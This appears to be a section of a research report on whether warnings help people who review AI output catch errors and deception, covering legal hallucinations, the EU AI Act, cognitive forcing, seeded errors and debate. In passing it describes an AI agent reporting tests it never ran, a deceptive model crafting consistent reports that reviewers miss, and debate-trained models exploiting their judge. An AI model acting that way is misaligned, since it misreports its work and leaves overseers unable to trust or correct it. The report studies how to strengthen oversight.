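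People can get better at telling real cases from false ones even when real cases are rare. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, about six women in a thousand had cancer detected. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The improvement came from a system that helped radiologists find suspicious areas, not from a warning to be careful.

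### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have had many warnings that AI can invent court cases. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The story was reported worldwide, and Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Chatbots carry disclaimers, and some courts have gone further than warnings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

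Invented citations have kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

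We can't tell from the count of bad filings whether the warnings failed unless we also know how many filings people prepared with AI. If courts caught 700 bad filings among 100,000 prepared with AI in one year, and 1,400 among 400,000 the next, the count would double while the rate fell by half. AI use seems to be growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

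The number of cases also depends on how hard courts look for them. Judges and opposing lawyers who have heard about invented citations are more likely to check for them, so a warning could raise the count by improving detection. Charlotin states that the database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in filings (reproduced in beSpacific, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Another tracker reached 100 British cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

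The counts also do not show who received a warning. Hicks notes that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who may never have read a judge's warning to lawyers. No database records false alarms, such as when a lawyer drops a sound argument because it came from a chatbot. Researchers could measure a warning's effect by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from courts that had introduced the warning and from similar courts that had not.

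The cases do prove that warnings have not eliminated invented citations, even though these are unusually easy to find. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case by name, so in the checking rule q is close to 1 and the check takes little effort, while a lawyer who skips it risks a penalty. Errors aren't especially rare either. UNC Law Library cites research in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. A lawyer who understood this would have good reason to check, so those who filed invented cases probably did not know the risk, did not think of it at the time or assumed that somebody else had checked.

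### The duty to keep overseers aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which is known as automation bias.

The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

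In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the requirement puts most of the responsibility on the provider, although automation bias also depends on how the employer organises the work. A provider can write a clear warning but can't control how long a recruiter has for each applicant. They also ask how a regulator could enforce a duty to enable awareness, and whether the law should address the bias itself. They propose that technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people use AI and hold both providers and employers responsible.

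In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let the blame fall on the person who was supposed to catch the error. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

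The experiments support much of this criticism. Knowing about automation bias has often failed to prevent it, and a warning led Kupfer's recruiters to rate their decisions more highly but did not significantly improve those decisions. The Act also names only the danger of relying too much on AI. An overseer could be fully aware of automation bias and still do the job badly by rejecting good outputs along with bad ones.

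There is still a reasonable case for the duty. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, which could matter a lot when a decision affects someone's job or liberty. Article 14 also combines awareness with the power to override the system. A caseworker who knows about the bias and has a legal role in resisting it is better placed to ask for more time or refuse to approve a doubtful result. Other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps that Laux and Ruschemeier identify. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and providers must state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances in which it may cause harm. This information is closer to the accuracy figures and failure descriptions that helped people in chatbot experiments.

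The requirement's effect depends largely on how regulators interpret "remain aware". If they accept a paragraph in the manual, overseers will probably forget it, as Green's argument would predict. The wording could also support a stricter reading that requires the provider to show that people still notice faults after months of routine work.

### Labels for chatbot users

Article 50 of the same Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. This notice isn't a warning in the sense used so far, because it doesn't cover whether the system errs or misleads. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a label had practically no effect on persuasion, but it may still serve its more basic purpose of preventing a machine from passing as a person.

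They suggest that the law should also require chatbots to disclose persuasive aims, and point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor. They argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a company with something to hide might describe its aims misleadingly. An audit could compare the disclosure with the company's instructions to the chatbot, but it would not reveal an aim that the model had picked up in training.

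American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. In New York, Senate bill S9051B would prohibit AI companions from having features considered unsafe for minors.

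Ibrahim and colleagues cite both measures as examples of a trend toward laws based on the assumption that warning labels help users resist harmful influence. The main message California requires is the plain AI label that had no detectable effect in their experiment. But their participants were adults who had one short conversation, while the law is largely about children who may talk to the same companion for months. A reminder to take a break could also help by ending the conversation, even if the child's opinion of the chatbot doesn't change.

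Ibrahim and colleagues recommend improving the chatbots' behaviour instead of relying on labels. The New York bill's ban on unsafe features follows the same approach and would protect a child who never reads the warning.

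## What oversight protocols should do with these findings

Employers whose staff review AI output have to give them instructions now, although the evidence is incomplete. They also have to decide when reviewers see the AI's answer, how many good outputs the team can tolerate rejecting, and what to do with the reviewers' verdicts.

### Naming the fault and the check

The most useful warning tells reviewers which outputs to doubt. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who knew which cases an AI handled badly corrected more of its mistakes in those cases and tended to rely on it more in others. This evidence is moderate because the groups were small and the benefit varied between tasks. The evidence for naming the system's aim is weaker. Disclosing a chatbot's aim reduced its influence, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. None of these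 experiments showed that people who know the aim still accept good output.

A warning should also give the reviewer something to check. Gaube and colleagues write that the signs of a problem have to be accessible, observable and timely, and that overseers have to be able to notice them. Suppose an AI agent that writes software sometimes reports tests it never ran. The warning should be "Compare the agent's summary with the test log" rather than "This agent may mislead you", which gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. The testing software has to write the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it. If there is no such log, the employer should create one first, because no warning makes a check worthwhile when it has almost no chance of finding the fault.

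The experimental support for this is mostly indirect. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when checking was more worthwhile.

Clear evidence may also prevent false alarms. When Chen and colleagues showed AI overseers customer reviews without naming the restaurants, about 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that the overseer couldn't connect the evidence to the recommendation. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and sharply reduced false alarms, although the more susceptible models still rejected some correct work. People may react differently, but labelling evidence is easy to try.

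The timing of a warning also seems to matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, such as towards a particular brand. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. When a separate program alerted them as the steering happened, they followed 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, but with only about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The 18-point drop concerns only steered recommendations, so it can't show whether the alerts put people off sound ones. Outside the laboratory, such alerts need a reliable detector of manipulation, which Smith and colleagues tried and failed to build.

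### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who has to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers, who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. An AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing.

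The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The first column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It also seems to have made them reject more good suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. By the same rough calculation, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. Forcing therefore probably made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as more suspicious. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three obstacles, so their result doesn't show that judging first works best.

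Later tests have had mixed results. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants from witness statements, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People who judged before seeing the AI's mistaken assessment were more accurate than people who judged afterwards. But the first group judged without the AI's help, so the comparison mainly shows that bad advice does harm, not that people who judge first resist the advice once they see it. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had judged first still followed the failing AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in psychiatric risk assessments. In their own experiment, requiring a written response to each alert had no detectable benefit. *Who Does What?* cites work in which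 forcing made automation bias worse.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites research suggesting that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the advice first.

There is moderate evidence that judging first helps reviewers catch more AI errors, but little that it improves their decisions overall. It also leaves a record of what reviewers thought before the AI influenced them. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on a system used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials there confirm or change the algorithm's rating without first recording their own. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. If officials recorded their own rating first, a manager could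 see whether they agreed with the algorithm or deferred to it.

An employer can also keep the two judgments separate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person decides when they disagree. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice. It was 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It is therefore a good way to use a mostly honest AI but a poor defence against a deceptive one. By a rough calculation, if the AI is right 77% of the time, as it was here, the procedure stops being worthwhile once accepting a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It also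 requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

### A budget for false alarms

Before issuing a warning, an employer should work out how many extra flags the team can handle. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs a week, 100 of them bad, and a second person spends 15 minutes on every flag. The table uses the hit and false alarm rates of the three reviewers in the earlier example.

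| Reviewer | Bad flagged (of 100) | Good flagged (of 900) | Hours on flags | Flags that are wrong | Accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 50 | 90 | 35 | 64% | 5.8% |
| Blanket distrust | 75 | 248 | 81 | 77% | 3.7% |
| Better discrimination | 75 | 90 | 41 | 55% | 3.0% |

If the team has 45 hours a week for second reviews, it can handle 180 flags. To catch 75 bad outputs within that limit, reviewers can wrongly flag at most 105 good ones, a false alarm rate of about 12%. Blanket distrust would produce far more flags, and the team would have to skip many or approve them unread. A reviewer with the same d' who kept to 180 flags would catch about 57 bad outputs.

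Employers can probably change reviewers' thresholds just by asking. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 airport screeners to be quicker to call a bag suspicious. They did, and eye tracking indicated that the instruction changed their decisions about the images without reducing search errors. Such an instruction is fine if the employer wants a lower threshold, but the result is another sign that urging people to be suspicious doesn't help them see more.

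Airports also limit the harm from a false alarm. Staff search a flagged bag again, and the passenger normally still flies. An employer can send flagged outputs to a second reviewer instead of deleting them. The case for a budget comes from decision theory and arithmetic, and there seem to be no trials comparing teams with and without one.

### When the verdicts train the model

If a developer trains a model on reviewers' verdicts, each false alarm labels a good answer as bad. A developer who trains only on accepted answers might still gain from blanket distrust, since 3.7% of those answers would be bad instead of 5.8%, though there would be fewer of them. But if the training also penalises rejected answers, 77% of the penalties would fall on good ones.

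Even then, training wouldn't necessarily favour bad answers. The distrustful reviewer accepts 72.5% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, a wider gap than the unwarned reviewer's 90% and 50%. If the wrong rejections are random, good answers still earn more reward on average. If raters only choose the better of two answers, being equally suspicious of both has little effect on their choice.

The danger is that a warning makes raters suspicious of a particular kind of answer. Suppose warned raters accept 45% of true answers that sound surprising and 60% of false answers that sound familiar. Training on their ratings would then push the model towards familiar falsehoods whenever the true answer is surprising. Raters who treat confident or technical language as a sign of deception could train a model to sound hesitant or to oversimplify. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that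 judges' systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. They also cite an experiment in which models trained by debate became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

None of the experiments on warnings trained a model on the verdicts, so the size of this problem is unknown. Developers can still take two inexpensive precautions. They can have someone recheck a sample of rejected answers before training, and they can let raters answer "cannot tell" and leave those answers out of the training data. But raters may not use that option if they have already seen AI advice. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy helped only modestly.

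### Hiding known errors in the work

An employer can't calculate a hit rate without knowing which outputs were bad. Airports solve this problem with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), this measures screeners' performance, gives them frequent feedback, and makes threats appear more often, which counters people's tendency to miss things they rarely find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

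Reviewers of AI output could get the same kind of test. Suppose an employer hides 50 known errors among 1,000 outputs, and the reviewers catch 30. The estimated hit rate is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so a rise from 60% to 70% the following month could easily be chance. If ten people shared the work, each saw only about five of the errors, far too few to judge anyone individually.

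The seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers find 24 real errors in the same batch and catch real errors at the same 60% rate as seeded ones, the batch contained about 24/0.6 = 40, and they missed about 16. But if they catch only 30% of real errors, it contained about 80, and they missed about 56.

To measure false alarms, the employer needs outputs that experts have confirmed are good. Reviewers should get feedback on how they judged these outputs as well as on the errors they missed. It also helps to ask reviewers what is wrong with each output they flag. Chen and colleagues count a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the actual fault, which separates detection from lucky guesses. The employer has to remove every seeded error before anyone uses the work.

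Seeded errors may be much easier to spot than real deception. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The researchers conclude that screeners probably detect less than 88% of real threats. Undercover tests suggest the gap could be large. According to Good Morning America, ABC News had reported that US inspectors smuggled weapons or explosive materials past screeners in 95% of attempts. These tests took place in a different country and covered the whole checkpoint, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

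Planted errors may be easier to catch than real deception. A person who plants an error in an AI's report usually changes one figure or sentence, which the rest of the text may then contradict, and can plant only kinds of error that somebody has thought of. A deceptive system can make the whole report consistent and may have learned which falsehoods reviewers miss. Employers can make planted errors harder to catch by reusing real faults that earlier reviewers missed, or by having another model write errors designed to get past reviewers. For airport screening, Riz à Porta and colleagues similarly recommend placing more threats inside bags, where only 8% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% for loose items in trays.

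The tests are useful only if someone reads the results. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, found that over a six-year period some airports had not reported data on how well screeners identified prohibited items. It also found that the national screening agency did not systematically analyse test results for trends, and recommended that the agency collect complete results and analyse them nationally.

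Good evidence supports seeding as a way to compare reviewers or spot a decline in their performance, since screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Feedback has moderate support. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned how reliable an adviser was only when they got feedback, but feedback also made them easier to mislead if the adviser had a good record.

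### The missing experiment

No experiment has varied both the warning and the model's honesty while measuring both kinds of mistake. A suitable design would have six groups. A third of participants would get no warning, a third a general warning, and a third a specific warning with a check they could carry out. Half of each third would review an honest model and half a deceptive one.

Both models would need to produce bad outputs, since d' can't be calculated without them. The honest model would make ordinary mistakes in 10% of its outputs, and the deceptive model would mislead in 10% of its outputs to serve an aim the researchers gave it. The good outputs could be the same for both. A warning about deception would deliberately be misplaced in the honest groups, because employers often don't know which kind of model they have and need to know what an unnecessary warning does.

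A study needs about 170 bad outputs per group to have an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the hit rate really rises from 50% to 65%. If 10% of outputs are bad, that means 1,700 outputs per group, or 10,200 across six groups. Making half the outputs bad would cut the total to about 2,000, but people who see faults in half the outputs behave differently from people who rarely see one.

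These numbers hold only if every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to be correlated. Suppose each person reviews 50 outputs, five of them bad, and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1. The required number of judgments then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each group needs about 48 people, for a total of 288 people and 14,400 judgments. Detecting the matching rise in d' takes about 20% more people, because the false alarm rate is uncertain too. Testing whether a warning helps more against the deceptive model than against the honest one takes about twice as many people per group, even if that difference is as large as the 15-point rise.

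The researchers should also ask people how confident they are in each verdict. The formula for d' assumes that bad outputs vary in suspiciousness as much as good ones do. In airport screening they vary more, since some threats are obvious and others are well hidden. When Sterchi and colleagues told screeners to flag more bags, d' fell, although a measure that allows for the unequal spread stayed constant:

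d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the good items divided by the spread of the bad ones. If there are no confidence ratings to estimate s, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d'.

The choice between d' and d_a could reverse a conclusion. Suppose s is 0.5 and a warning raises the hit rate from 50% to 66% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Then d' falls from 1.64 to about 1.25, which suggests the warning made people worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. But d_a barely changes, from 1.04 to 1.05, so people have only become more suspicious. Some of the falls in d' in earlier experiments may have the same cause. Among the Estonian students, d' was half as large in the group that took a lesson about ChatGPT as in the other group, but d_a with s = 0.5 was only about a third lower.

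### If stronger models leave less to check

A serious objection to this advice is that it depends on people being able to find the AI's faults. As models improve, their obvious mistakes disappear, and reviewers may be unable to find the faults that remain. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the people working with it, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

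Some checks don't require the reviewer to know as much as the model. A person can confirm that a cited court case exists, or that an agent ran the tests it reported, without being able to write the brief or the program. A more capable model doesn't make these checks harder unless it can tamper with the records. But the checks cover only part of what can go wrong. For example, an argument that misleads by leaving something out may pass them all.

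Another model can also look for the faults. Carro and colleagues' participants became more accurate after reading a debate between two advanced models, and the accuracy of groups that combined their answers by weighted voting rose from 46% to 65%. According to research the paper cites, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers, a condition that stronger models should meet more often. But the debaters may miss the same faults. When weaker AIs replaced the human judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

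The objection is probably right about the hardest work, and a team can use seeded errors to tell when its work is that hard. If reviewers flag difficult seeded errors no more often than they flag outputs known to be good, their d' on those errors is zero. A stronger warning would then only make them reject more outputs, good and bad alike, and the employer would need to add another safeguard or stop using the system for that work.
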